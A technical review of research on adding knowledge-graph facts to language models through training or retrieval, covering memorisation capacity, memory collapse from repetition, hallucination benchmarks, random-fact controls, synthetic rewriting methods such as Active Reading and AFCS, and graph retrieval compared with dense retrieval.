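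Comparing the two kinds of training by number of passes is therefore misleading. One pass through the web may show a model Dante's birthplace thousands of times in varied sentences, while each pass through a graph shows it once, always in the same form. Exposures, the number of times a model sees a fact, are a better basis for comparison. A long-tail entity that two web pages mention has fewer exposures than any triple in the DeepMind experiment after 20 passes. The results are thus most informative about rare facts, which are also the ones that supporters of verbalisation most want to add.

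These results may still overstate the difficulty, because the models saw no variation in wording and had no general knowledge of language to build on. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently, particularly on unseen facts.

### Catching the remaining errors

If training cannot remove all the false answers, a second program might flag them. The team trained detectors for each of its language models. The best kind started as a copy of the language model and was trained to judge whether the object in a finished triple was false. The researchers scored these detectors on precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) and recall (the share of false answers that are flagged), combined over all possible thresholds for flagging an answer. Detectors scored worse for larger and longer-trained language models.

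The paper treats this score as independent of how common false answers are, but precision depends on that rate. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of false answers and 5 percent of true ones. If 1,000 of 2,000 answers are false, it flags 800 false answers and 50 true ones, a precision of 94 percent. If only 100 are false, it flags 80 false answers and 95 true ones, and precision drops to 46 percent, even though the detector is just as good at telling true answers from false ones. Some of the decline must therefore come from larger models making fewer errors, and the researchers did not correct for this. The decline is still a problem in practice, because users of a more accurate model would get more false alarms for every error caught.

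### Estimates in bits per parameter

Other researchers have tried to measure a model's capacity in bits, the unit of information in one yes-or-no choice. If an object could be any of N equally likely candidates, learning which one takes log₂ N bits. Picking one of 200 countries takes about 8 bits, one day in a century about 15, and one of Wikidata's 122 million entries about 27.

The best-known estimate comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who trained models on synthetic facts and concluded that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that this took 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

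In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained some of these models on random data, which contains no patterns, so a model could predict it better than chance only by memorising it. On real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns. The higher figure is probably less relevant to knowledge graphs, because it measures storage of arbitrary sequences rather than of facts that someone can ask about.

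*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two estimates as the ends of a range and works backward from the facts a model has stored to estimate its size when the developer hasn't disclosed it.

These figures allow a rough calculation of how much of Wikidata a model with 7 billion parameters could hold. It rests on four assumptions:

- Wikidata has 1.65 billion statements, as it did in early 2025.
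- Each statement takes 27 bits, as if its object could be any entry in Wikidata.
- The question supplies the subject and the relation, so the model has to store only the object.
- The model uses its whole capacity for these statements.

The number of statements is then

parameters × bits per parameter / bits per statement = 7 × 10⁹ × 2 / 27 ≈ 520 million

| Bits per parameter | Where the estimate comes from | Statements | Share of Wikidata |
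|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Synthetic facts, 100 exposures each | 260 million | 16% |
| 2 | Synthetic facts, 1,000 exposures each | 520 million | 31% |
| 3.6 | Random data | 930 million | 57% |

The second assumption makes the estimated number of facts too low for countries and occupations, which have few likely values, and too high for long titles. The fourth certainly makes the estimate too high, since a model also has to store grammar, the spelling of names and everything else it can do.

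Experiments that count correct answers suggest a much lower capacity. The largest DeepMind model had about 250 parameters for every triple in the smaller sample. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 3.2 billion bits, about 18 times the size of the sample's 6.5 million triples at 27 bits each, but it still got 5 percent of them wrong. At 250 parameters per triple, a 7-billion-parameter model would hold 28 million statements, less than 2 percent of Wikidata.

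Lu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. That is about 600 parameters per fact, if they counted facts as above. The 2-bit rule implies that only 22 billion parameters would be enough.

One likely reason for the gap is that a count in bits includes partial knowledge. A model that has narrowed Dante's birthplace to two cities has stored nearly all 27 bits, but it may still name the wrong city. Lu and colleagues may also have counted Wikidata's contents differently. Either way, a model of this size could not store all of Wikidata, and the number of statements it could reliably recite is probably closer to tens of millions than to hundreds of millions.

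Storing facts takes training text as well as space in the model. At 12 tokens per one-fact sentence, showing a model 520 million facts 1,000 times each would take about 6 trillion tokens, three times as much text as the whole of Common Corpus. Covering only a small field takes far less text and space. A company with 100,000 facts about its products would need 1.2 billion tokens for the same number of exposures, and the facts would take up a tiny fraction of a 7-billion-parameter model.

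The number of times a model must see a fact to learn it may also depend on how common related facts are. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which relates factual recall to model size and topic frequency, cites further evidence that frequent facts crowd out related rare ones. PretrainRL is meant to solve this problem.

### When more repetition makes recall worse

If a model fails to learn a rare fact because it has seen it too few times, the obvious remedy is to repeat the fact. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025), Lv, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, looked for the point at which repetition stops helping. They pretrained seven models from scratch on educational web pages, ranging from 137 million to 3 billion parameters.

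The researchers chose 28,108 triples from Wikidata with six relations: capital, colour, industry, location, material and shape. They removed every paragraph containing the subject, relation and object of any one of these triples, which left 58 billion tokens. Then they wrote each triple as a sentence with a fixed template, such as "The capital of {subject} is {object}", and inserted between 10 and 10,000 copies of each sentence at random places in the text.

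The test consisted of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers of similar style and length written by GPT-4. The researchers appended each of the four options to the question and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. A model with no knowledge would score about 25 percent.

Scores rose with the number of copies, reached a peak and then fell. With enough copies, the models did worse than models that had never seen the inserted sentences. Lv and colleagues call this memory collapse. They describe the share of correct answers P as a function of the number of copies F:

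P(F) = a F^b exp(−cF)

The power F^b represents the benefit of repetition, and the exponential represents the damage, which is negligible at first and eventually dominates. To find the best number of copies, take the logarithm,

ln P = ln a + b ln F − cF

and set its derivative to zero:

b/F − c = 0, so F* = b/c

The second derivative, −b/F², is negative when b is positive, so this is a maximum. If b were 0.2 and c were 0.0004 (invented values), the best number of copies would be 500. A moderate overshoot would do little harm. With 1,000 copies, the score would still be 94 percent of its maximum, but with 5,000 it would be only 26 percent.

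This formula fitted the measurements better than four others the researchers tried, with an R² of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit). But it cannot be right at the extremes. It predicts a score of zero for a model that has seen no copies, whereas guessing alone gives 25 percent.

Larger models scored higher at every frequency but reached their peak with fewer copies. Lv and colleagues use a second formula to predict the best number of copies for a large model from experiments on small ones:

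F*(C) = A / C^α + E, with C = 6ND

Here C approximates the training computation, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, α and E are constants fitted to the data. According to this formula, more computation always means fewer copies. But when the researchers increased the training text to 75 and then 100 billion tokens, which also increases C, the peak moved to more copies. They suggest that a model forgets more between copies when they are further apart. The formula can therefore hold only for a fixed amount of text, and a developer would have to refit it for every new budget.

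### Too much knowledge or too many copies

Every model received the same 28,108 facts and only the number of copies varied, so the collapse that Lv and colleagues attribute to infusing too much knowledge occurred without any increase in the amount of knowledge. A lack of space cannot explain it either. At 27 bits each, the facts come to about 760,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest model could store 274 million bits, so the facts would have filled about 0.3 percent of its capacity.

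Larger models tolerated fewer copies, which also suggests that repetition caused the damage. If the models had run out of capacity, larger ones should have tolerated more. Larger models memorise a text after fewer readings, so they would overlearn a repeated sentence sooner. The copies also took up little of the training text. At about 10 tokens per sentence, 1,000 copies of every fact make up around half a percent of 58 billion tokens, and 10,000 copies about 5 percent.

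The cause is less clear. The training sentences were statements and the test items were questions, so a model could have learned to complete "The material of the bottle is" perfectly but become worse at answering "What is the material of the bottle?" The researchers did not report how well the models completed the original sentences, which would show whether the models had lost the facts or only the ability to use them in another form. Alternatively, a model trained on thousands of sentences like "The colour of … is red" may learn to answer with common colours regardless of the subject.

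The researchers tested whether varied wording helps by comparing 100 copies of one template with 10 copies of each of 10 templates and one copy of each of 100 templates. Variety helped the smallest models and made little difference to the others. They tried this only at 100 copies per fact, so it is unknown whether varied sentences would still cause a collapse at 1,000 or 10,000. EntiGraph gives some reason to think they would not, since its accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of varied text. But it used a different kind of test and a larger, already pretrained model, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

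### New facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs far less text than pretraining, so it is an attractive way to add facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined the risks in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on questions made from Wikidata triples and varied the share of questions about facts unknown to the model. They counted a fact as unknown if the original model never gave the right answer when asked many times with different prompts.

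The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already had. As it learned them, it became worse at other questions, including ones it could answer before, and the damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, mainly because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. One explanation for the damage is that training a model to answer questions when it lacks the facts also teaches it, more generally, to answer without having the facts.

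Later work suggests that the harm depends on the mix of facts in the training data. Pletenev and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, added varying numbers of new facts to Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA. Results were best when they mixed in facts the model already knew. Even then, the model's scores on other question sets fell, and it declined to answer less often. When the new facts were mostly about a few entities, it tended to give those entities in answer to other questions.

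The successful attempts to add facts at later stages more closely resembled pretraining. EntiGraph and SKILL both mixed web text into continued pretraining, whereas ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged the model in the PretrainRL experiments. No study has compared continued pretraining and fine-tuning on a current model using the same facts and the same number of tokens, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the stage of training and how much from the other text in the mixture.

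### Where the leading models stand

Current models are much larger than any in these experiments, and most of their developers do not publish their size or training text. The available evidence comes from question sets. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) present one in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers a revised version from October 2026, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

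The figure that attracts most attention is the hallucination rate, which the firm defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

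We cannot conclude that Argon has stored more facts. The table gives three models' accuracy, hallucination rate and share of all questions answered wrongly. The last column is calculated from the other figures. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is also calculated, from its accuracy and its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers |
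|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 57 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | 2 |

Fable answered the most questions correctly by a wide margin, and it usually guessed when it lacked an answer. Argon answered fewer than half correctly and nearly always acknowledged when it could not answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy and the highest hallucination rate of the four.

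LFM3-1.7B, a small model whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, is a clearer example of the same point. Its hallucination rate of 8 percent is one of the lowest on the results page. It cannot have stored more than a fraction of what the leading models have, but it declines most of the questions it can't answer, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Developers can change this behaviour without adding facts. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives that model a rate of 15 percent on the previous version of the test, so rates are comparable only within one version.

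Accuracy is the figure relevant to storage, and it shows that the largest models have memorised a great deal of specialised knowledge. But it doesn't show how many facts a model holds, because the firm removed the easiest questions, and nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows how often the training text stated each answer.

### An experiment that could settle the choice

The studies above either trained small models or tested large ones whose training text is secret. A decisive experiment would have to train large models on known text. Researchers could draw a million facts from a fixed copy of Wikidata and sort them by how often ordinary text mentions their subjects. They would remove those facts from a large collection of web text, including statements of them that a search for matching words would miss, and train models of several sizes, from about 1 billion to at least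 70 billion parameters, on the remaining text.

One version of each model would also train on sentences stating the million facts in varied wording, with each fact appearing 10, 100 or 1,000 times. A second version would train on the same number of additional tokens of ordinary text and look the facts up in the graph. A third could learn to use lookups from the start of pretraining, as Limited Memory Language Models do. All versions would answer the same questions, worded in ways that none had seen, including some that cannot be answered from the graph. The researchers would also measure general abilities to see what the memorised facts had displaced. They would then change 1 percent of the facts and record the resources each version needs to reflect the changes.

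The cost comparison depends on how many questions people ask before the facts change. Training takes about 6N operations per token for a model with N parameters, and reading a prompt takes about 2N. If each of the million facts needs 1,000 exposures of 12 tokens, training on them takes 12 billion tokens. If a lookup adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, the two approaches cost the same after

(6N × 12 × 10⁹) / (2N × 1,000) = 36 million questions

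This estimate doesn't count writing the sentences or running the search. With 100 exposures, the break-even point would be 3.6 million questions. If lookups added only 100 tokens in the original case, it would rise to 360 million. The experiment would replace these assumptions with measured values. Training would be the better choice for a given set of facts if the trained model matched lookup on the rarest of them, kept its other abilities and answered more questions than the break-even number before its next update.

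## Whether the gains come from the graph or from the text made with it

A model trained on a graph's facts usually gets more training text than the model it is compared with, often in more varied wording, and some methods also give it extra weights or inputs. Sceptics argue that these differences could account for most of the gains that researchers credit to knowledge graphs. If they are right, a graph is a complicated way to produce training text, and a developer could do as well by having a language model rewrite the source documents a few more times.

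Many published comparisons cannot answer this objection. In the SKILL experiment, for example, the control model trained for half as many steps as the models that read triples. Each rival explanation calls for a control of its own:

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| More text | The same number of tokens of ordinary text, or of the source documents |
| More varied text | The same number of tokens of rewritten text, from the same writing model but without a graph |
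| Knowledge that the writing model adds | A writing model no stronger than the model in training |
| Noise that happens to help training | Random facts, or random numbers, in place of the right facts |
| Extra weights or inputs | The same additions, trained without access to the graph |

Noise could also explain the gains. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples may overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of those examples that don't hold elsewhere. Small random changes to the input make overfitting harder, so adding even meaningless numbers to the input can raise the model's test score.

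### Random facts in place of the right ones

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) applied the control for noise to five systems that feed graph facts into BERT and similar models, using 12 datasets. The team fine-tuned and tested each system once with the facts that matched the names in the text and once with facts drawn at random from the same graph. For three systems, it also tried random numbers. The table gives F-scores, averaged over five runs for every version except plain BERT.

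| System and test | BERT, no graph | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, entity typing (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| K-BERT, names in medical records | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| ERNIE, relation classification (FewRel) | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | not reported |

On Open Entity, ERNIE beat BERT by 1.8 points whether it received the right entities or random ones. In most of the other comparisons, matched and random facts gave scores within a point of each other. When the team swapped the entities that a finished ERNIE model received with each test sentence, more than 99.6 percent of its answers on TACRED stayed the same. Matched facts, random facts and noise all reduced overfitting on Open Entity, as expected under the noise explanation, which the team offers only as a hypothesis.

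FewRel is the exception. The team suspects, but did not test, that the graph supplied the answers there. ERNIE's entity vectors come from TransE, so subtracting one entity's vector from the other's approximates the relation between them, which is what a model has to name in FewRel.

The team substituted facts only during fine-tuning and testing. ERNIE was pretrained with matched facts, so its weights could have retained some of them. Most of the tasks also involve labeling names or relations in a sentence that already contains the evidence, so a system could store many new facts without scoring higher.

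Matched facts did help when they were few and simple. The team used WordNet, a dictionary-like graph of 117,000 concepts, to make a pruned graph of concepts, and added one short statement for each name, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and an animal. On FewRel, a BERT model scored 87.3 with the right concepts and 83.4 with random ones. On Open Entity, the difference was only 0.4 points, within the variation between runs. On TACRED it was 5.5 points, but the runs with random concepts varied too much for that figure to mean much. When the team instead attached Wikidata triples to each name, the advantage of matched over random facts generally shrank as the number of triples grew.

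Raman, Chan and colleagues had earlier corrupted the graph itself in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020). They trained question-answering models that combined BERT with ConceptNet, then altered every link in the graph and retested the trained models. On OpenBookQA, BERT alone scored 62.0 percent and one of the combined models scored 66.8 percent. That model still scored between 66.6 and 67.3 percent after the researchers changed the relations, rewired the links or deleted all but ten of them. When they replaced its whole summary of the graph with zeros, it scored 64.8 percent, so it kept more than half of its gain over BERT without any information from the graph at test time.

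On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, simple scrambling lowered the same model's score from 56.9 to 53.4 percent, which was also BERT's score. Its questions were built from ConceptNet, which may be why the graph's contents mattered. SKILL had also helped mainly on questions derived from a graph.

### How much of the graph a model retains

If random facts work as well as the right ones, a model probably retains little of what the graph contains. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, tried to measure this for ERNIE and for K-Adapter, which adds three trainable layers to RoBERTa. They compared each entity's vector before and after training with the graph, then used a small network to reproduce the change by mixing in the vectors of the entity's neighbours. If a neighbour made up more than a tenth of the mixture, they counted the triple between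 the two entities as learned.

By this measure, the two systems learned about 20 to 30 percent of the triples. K-Adapter learned fewer than one in 10,000 of the dates of birth and death. The researchers then retrained K-Adapter on only the 10 percent of its training sentences that expressed learned triples. Leaving out the rest made almost no difference to its scores on two entity-typing tests. It scored 75.95 on Open Entity, compared with 75.94 when trained on all the sentences, and 76.59 on the second test, compared with 76.69.

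But the measure is indirect. Hou and colleagues chose the threshold of a tenth by judgement, and the network ignores relation labels, so it cannot distinguish a place of birth from a place of death. The measure also showed no correlation between the number of sentences about a triple and whether K-Adapter had learned it. This is odd, since repetition clearly helps language models learn facts, up to a point, and it may reflect a weakness of the measure. The facts ERNIE did learn seem to have been useful. When Hou and colleagues removed the test examples that involved those facts, ERNIE's score on the rest was more than 20 points lower, although the remaining examples may simply have been harder.

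These systems are old and small, but a more recent one failed a similar test. G-Retriever looks up a relevant piece of a graph and gives it to a language model twice, as text and as a single vector computed by a graph neural network. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the vector was almost identical for every graph. A version trained with a constant vector instead did at least as well on all three question sets. On WebQSP, for example, it scored 71.3 percent, against 70.3 for the original. Removing the text version of the graph lowered scores by 19 to 51 points, so the model was getting the facts from the text.

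The vector still mattered, because setting it to zero lowered scores by about 60 to 80 points. It acted as a general instruction that the model had learned to expect. Di Francesco and colleagues also developed a training method that made the vectors differ from graph to graph, but the language model did not always use the difference. ConceptFormer supplied its vectors without a text version of the same facts, so its language model was more likely to use them. A constant vector would be a useful control there too, to show how much of the gain came from practice on similar sentences.

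### Varied text without a graph

Random facts are a poor control for methods that turn a graph into prose, because false sentences would teach a model false facts. For these methods, the main alternative explanations for any gains are the amount and variety of the text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) shows how much varied text can achieve without a graph. A language model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as placing events on a timeline, linking a fact to related ones or quizzing itself. It then applies each strategy separately, and the results become training text.

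The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested this on 3,449 SimpleQA questions with answers from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B either on the relevant articles or on about 4 billion words generated from them, then had the model answer the questions without access to the articles.

| Training text | Correct answers, percent |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4 |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9 |
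| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 |

The prompt for this version of Active Reading described the test the model would take, but a general prompt did nearly as well, at 63.3 percent. The writing model's knowledge does not explain the gain. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on text from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 62.3 percent, slightly less than training it on text it wrote itself. Yang had similarly found that EntiGraph worked when the model writing the text was no stronger than the one being trained.

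The table shows that paraphrasing is too weak a baseline to show that graphs help. EntiGraph's advantage over paraphrases could come from its connections between entities or from giving the writing model a new task each time. Active Reading also gives the model a new task each time, but it doesn't need a list of entities. Nobody has compared the two directly. Lin and colleagues left EntiGraph out because the original study had found it weaker than generated questions and answers. Some of the strategies their model generated also resemble concept maps, so Active Reading sometimes produces a rough graph.

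Lin and colleagues then applied their method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. They trained the same kind of model on four passes through this text, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and its score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent. They did not train a model on as many tokens of unaltered Wikipedia, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the amount of text and how much from its variety.

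### Atomic facts against triples

The most direct comparison between text from a graph and other text comes from AFCS (Atomic-Fact-Conditioned Synthesis), which Wang and colleagues at Tencent published in October 2026. They start from the observation that a model rewriting a passage decides for itself which facts to keep. It usually keeps the main events and often drops minor people, rows of tables and exact dates. AFCS therefore lists the facts before any rewriting begins:

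1. A language model extracts atomic facts from each article, with separate prompts for tables, lists, numbers and prose. About 6.7 million English Wikipedia articles yielded 312.7 million facts, only a third of them from ordinary prose.
2. The same model checks each fact against the passage it came from and discards unsupported ones.
3. The model writes training text about the remaining facts in four formats: summaries, rewrites, continuations of a given opening, and questions whose answer is the fact.

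The researchers checked the extraction on 500 articles. About 94 percent of the extracted facts were correct, and the extractor found 88 percent of the facts in the articles. One fact that would not fit a simple triple is the physician Edzard Ernst's statement that a therapy called zero balancing seemed to have no published evidence behind it.

Wang and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on several kinds of text made from the same articles. Each kind of generated text had the same budget of 20 billion training tokens. For the version based on canonical triples, the writing model extracted only facts of the form entity, relation, value, then wrote about each triple while also given the source passage. For other versions, it was given a chunk of an article without a list of facts. Two established methods of this kind, WRAP and Nemotron-CC, rewrite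 passages with four and five different prompts, respectively. The table gives accuracy in percent, without retrieval.

| Training text | SimpleQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.63 | 23.06 | 27.78 |
| The Wikipedia articles themselves | 3.90 | 25.23 | 28.26 |
| Text from canonical triples | 3.85 | 25.10 | 27.20 |
| Adapted EntiGraph | 3.91 | 23.53 | 26.56 |
| WRAP | 3.99 | 25.74 | 27.08 |
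| Nemotron-CC | 3.99 | 26.42 | 27.40 |
| Text from chunks | 4.21 | 27.43 | 28.94 |
| Text from atomic facts (AFCS) | 5.63 | 29.80 | 29.82 |

Text from triples was no better than plain Wikipedia, and the adapted EntiGraph was worse than plain Wikipedia on PopQA. The standard errors on SimpleQA are between 0.15 and 0.3 points, so the small differences there mean little, but AFCS's lead is much larger than these errors.

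The PopQA scores also partly support the sceptics. Training on the original articles raised the base model's score by 2.2 points. Rewriting the articles in chunks added another 2.2, and listing the facts before rewriting added a further 2.4. About two thirds of AFCS's gain therefore did not require extracting facts. On SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure details, listing the facts accounted for 1.4 of the 2.0 points gained.

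AFCS helped most with little-known subjects. The next table gives PopQA accuracy by the subject's monthly page views, for this model and for a 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way.

| Monthly page views | 7B base | 7B with AFCS | 32B base | 32B with AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 25.1 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 40.3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 36.8 |
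| Over 10,000 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |

For the most popular subjects, the smaller model gained nothing, and the larger one did slightly worse with AFCS than with WRAP or Nemotron-CC. This is consistent with the argument for verbalising graphs, since ordinary pretraining already covers the facts about famous subjects.

AFCS did not help the larger model combine facts. The model scored 35.40 percent on HotpotQA with AFCS and 35.29 percent with plain Wikipedia. On PopQA, it still scored 5.3 points higher with AFCS than with plain Wikipedia.

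Variants of the 7-billion-parameter experiment show which parts of AFCS mattered. Leaving out the check against the source lowered scores only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.49 percent on SimpleQA and from 29.80 to 29.77 percent on PopQA. Most of the extracted facts were already correct, and the same model both extracted and checked them, so the check probably had few errors to remove and missed some of those. Using only questions and answers lowered the PopQA score to 27.03 percent, slightly below the version made from chunks, so varying the format mattered as much on that test as listing the facts. Also discarding half of the facts and writing more questions about the rest lowered the PopQA score further, to 24.84 percent.

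### Coverage or variety

Wang and colleagues designed AFCS to cover more of the facts in its source. They consider their results consistent with a benefit from broader coverage, and also from stating each fact several times and in several formats, but they do not claim to have shown that coverage caused the higher scores. To measure it, they had another model judge whether the generated text stated each of a sample of facts from the source article exactly and attached it to the right subject. AFCS's text covered 85.1 percent of the facts, Nemotron-CC's 77.0 percent and WRAP's 73.0 percent. The differences were largest for articles with many facts:

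| Training text | 1 to 19 facts | 20 to 99 facts | 100 or more | Facts in lists and tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 90.3 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Nemotron-CC | 83.5 | 84.6 | 66.5 | 78.8 |
| WRAP | 82.2 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 72.9 |
| Chunks | 80.4 | 78.9 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Canonical triples | 70.3 | 65.2 | 58.4 | 53.5 |

Coverage does not predict accuracy very closely. Text from chunks covered less than Nemotron-CC's text in most categories but gave better results on all three question sets. The sampled facts also have the same fields as AFCS's own records, so they probably came from its extractor, which would make the comparison too favourable to AFCS.

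Lin and colleagues concluded that coverage was not the main reason some of their methods taught the model more than others. They checked whether each method's text contained the answers to 100 of their questions. With enough text, every method covered most of the questions, and coverage differed little between methods. Generating questions and answers gave the highest coverage but taught the model less than Active Reading did. The more effective methods generally produced text with fewer repeated phrases, so the researchers suggest that variety explains the differences.

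The amount of text each team generated could reconcile the two findings. Twenty billion tokens for 6.7 million articles is about 3,000 tokens per article, or 64 for each of AFCS's facts. With so little text, the writing model may never mention some facts. In the main Active Reading experiment, the articles were about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia, so the generated text came to over half a million words per article. With that much text, almost any method will mention most of the facts, and the remaining differences between methods would come mainly from how they present them. Neither team varied the amount of text per article enough to confirm this explanation.

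It would also explain why the AFCS model's scores are so low. Its Wikipedia collection contained the answers to 55.5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, and the model answered 6.2 percent of them correctly. With 64 attempts per question, it answered 37.5 percent of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 29.6 percent for the base model and 34.5 percent for the WRAP model. Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. Still, the WRAP model's gain over the base model was 4.9 points with 64 attempts and only 0.3 with one, so it had learned more from the rewritten text than its single answers showed.

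### How far the results count against graphs

AFCS may not have been a fair test of EntiGraph. EntiGraph's creators designed it for small collections and generated about 1.7 million tokens for each QuALITY article, nearly 600 times the 3,000 tokens per article that AFCS allows. Within that limit, EntiGraph can cover only a few of the possible pairs of entities, so most of the connections it was meant to explain will be missing. A rival team also made the adaptation, and its paper gives few details. EntiGraph may well do better with more text per article. However, text about connections would be expected to help most on HotpotQA, where questions join facts from two articles, and the model trained on EntiGraph's text scored below the base model there. Part of the reason may be that EntiGraph never pairs entities from different articles.

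The poor result for triples is also hard to interpret because the triple version seems to have used a single extraction prompt, while AFCS used four, adapted to tables, lists, numbers and prose. A single general prompt had missed about half of the facts in lists and tables even when it wasn't restricted to triples, and the text made from triples also missed nearly half of them. The single prompt alone might therefore explain much of the lower coverage, and more careful extraction could have captured many of these facts as triples.

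Moiseev and colleagues found that triples worked at least as well as sentences for their largest model, which offers some support for this reading. A triple is therefore an adequate format for a fact that fits into it. The trouble more likely comes from facts that extractors leave out, or that lose their dates and circumstances when reduced to a triple.

Atomic facts have structure too. AFCS stores each one as a subject, a predicate and a value, together with the passage that supports it, and its prompt for prose calls for a specific named entity as the subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a graph with qualifiers or a flexible set of relations could represent many of the same facts. Their experiment is better evidence against a narrow choice of facts than against structured facts in general. It does show that a developer can get the benefit without fixed relations, entity linking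 or links between facts.

Links make a store of facts a graph, but there is little evidence that they improve training text. EntiGraph does not use them, since it pairs every entity with every other. Synthesize-on-Graph does, but its advantage over EntiGraph may come partly from its worked answers. Template sentences made from the graph gave most of DRAGON's gain without any training on links.

### A control that would isolate the graph

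A decisive experiment would keep the facts the same and change only which ones appear together. Researchers could extract one list of atomic facts from a document collection and have one model write four sets of training text from it:

- Each fact on its own, with its source passage.
- Groups of facts that share entities, chosen by following links in a graph.
- Groups of the same size, chosen at random.
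- Groups chosen by a language model that reads the documents but has no graph.

Every fact would have to appear equally often and in the same mix of formats in each set, and the sets would need the same total number of tokens. A fifth model would train on the original documents for the same number of tokens. The researchers would repeat the comparison at about 3,000, 100,000 and a million tokens per article, because how much coverage and variety matter seems to depend on that number. They would also need several training runs for each version, since some of the differences in these studies are less than a point.

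If groups of linked facts beat random groups on questions that require combining facts, the graph's structure contributes something that more text, or more varied text, would not. If groups chosen by a language model do equally well, the connections matter but can be found without a graph. If single facts do as well as any of the groups, the graph contributes only a list of things to write about. The nearest existing result comes from KARMA, which lost most of its gain on MedQA when it used randomly chosen paths, though the method had been tuned using that exam.

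## Whether graph retrieval beats ordinary search

The case for graph retrieval is that it links related information before anyone asks a question. For the question about Erik Hort's birthplace, a single search used these links to find the passage about Montebello, which dense retrieval alone had not ranked in its top three.

Sceptics reply that a capable model can make the same connection by searching twice. It looks up Hort, reads that he was born in Montebello, then looks up Montebello. The extra search takes time, but only when someone asks a question that needs it. To build a graph, a language model usually has to read every document in advance, and any fact it fails to extract is missing from the graph.

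The answer may also depend on where the graph comes from. A graph extracted from documents adds no facts to them, so at best it makes their facts easier to find. A curated graph such as UMLS can hold facts that none of the available documents state, and searching those documents would not find them. Most published comparisons test only extracted graphs.

### One search per question

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared dense retrieval with several graph methods on the same documents. GPT-4o mini built the graphs and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. The researchers tested Microsoft's GraphRAG in two modes. Local search looks up entities that match the question, along with their relationships and the reports on small communities. Global search uses only the reports on large communities. The table gives F-scores for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the percentage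 of correct answers for the other tests.

| Test | Dense retrieval | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (mostly single facts) | 64.8 | 63.0 | 54.5 | 61.0 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 60.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 63.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG, all questions | 67.0 | 69.0 | 64.4 | 70.3 |
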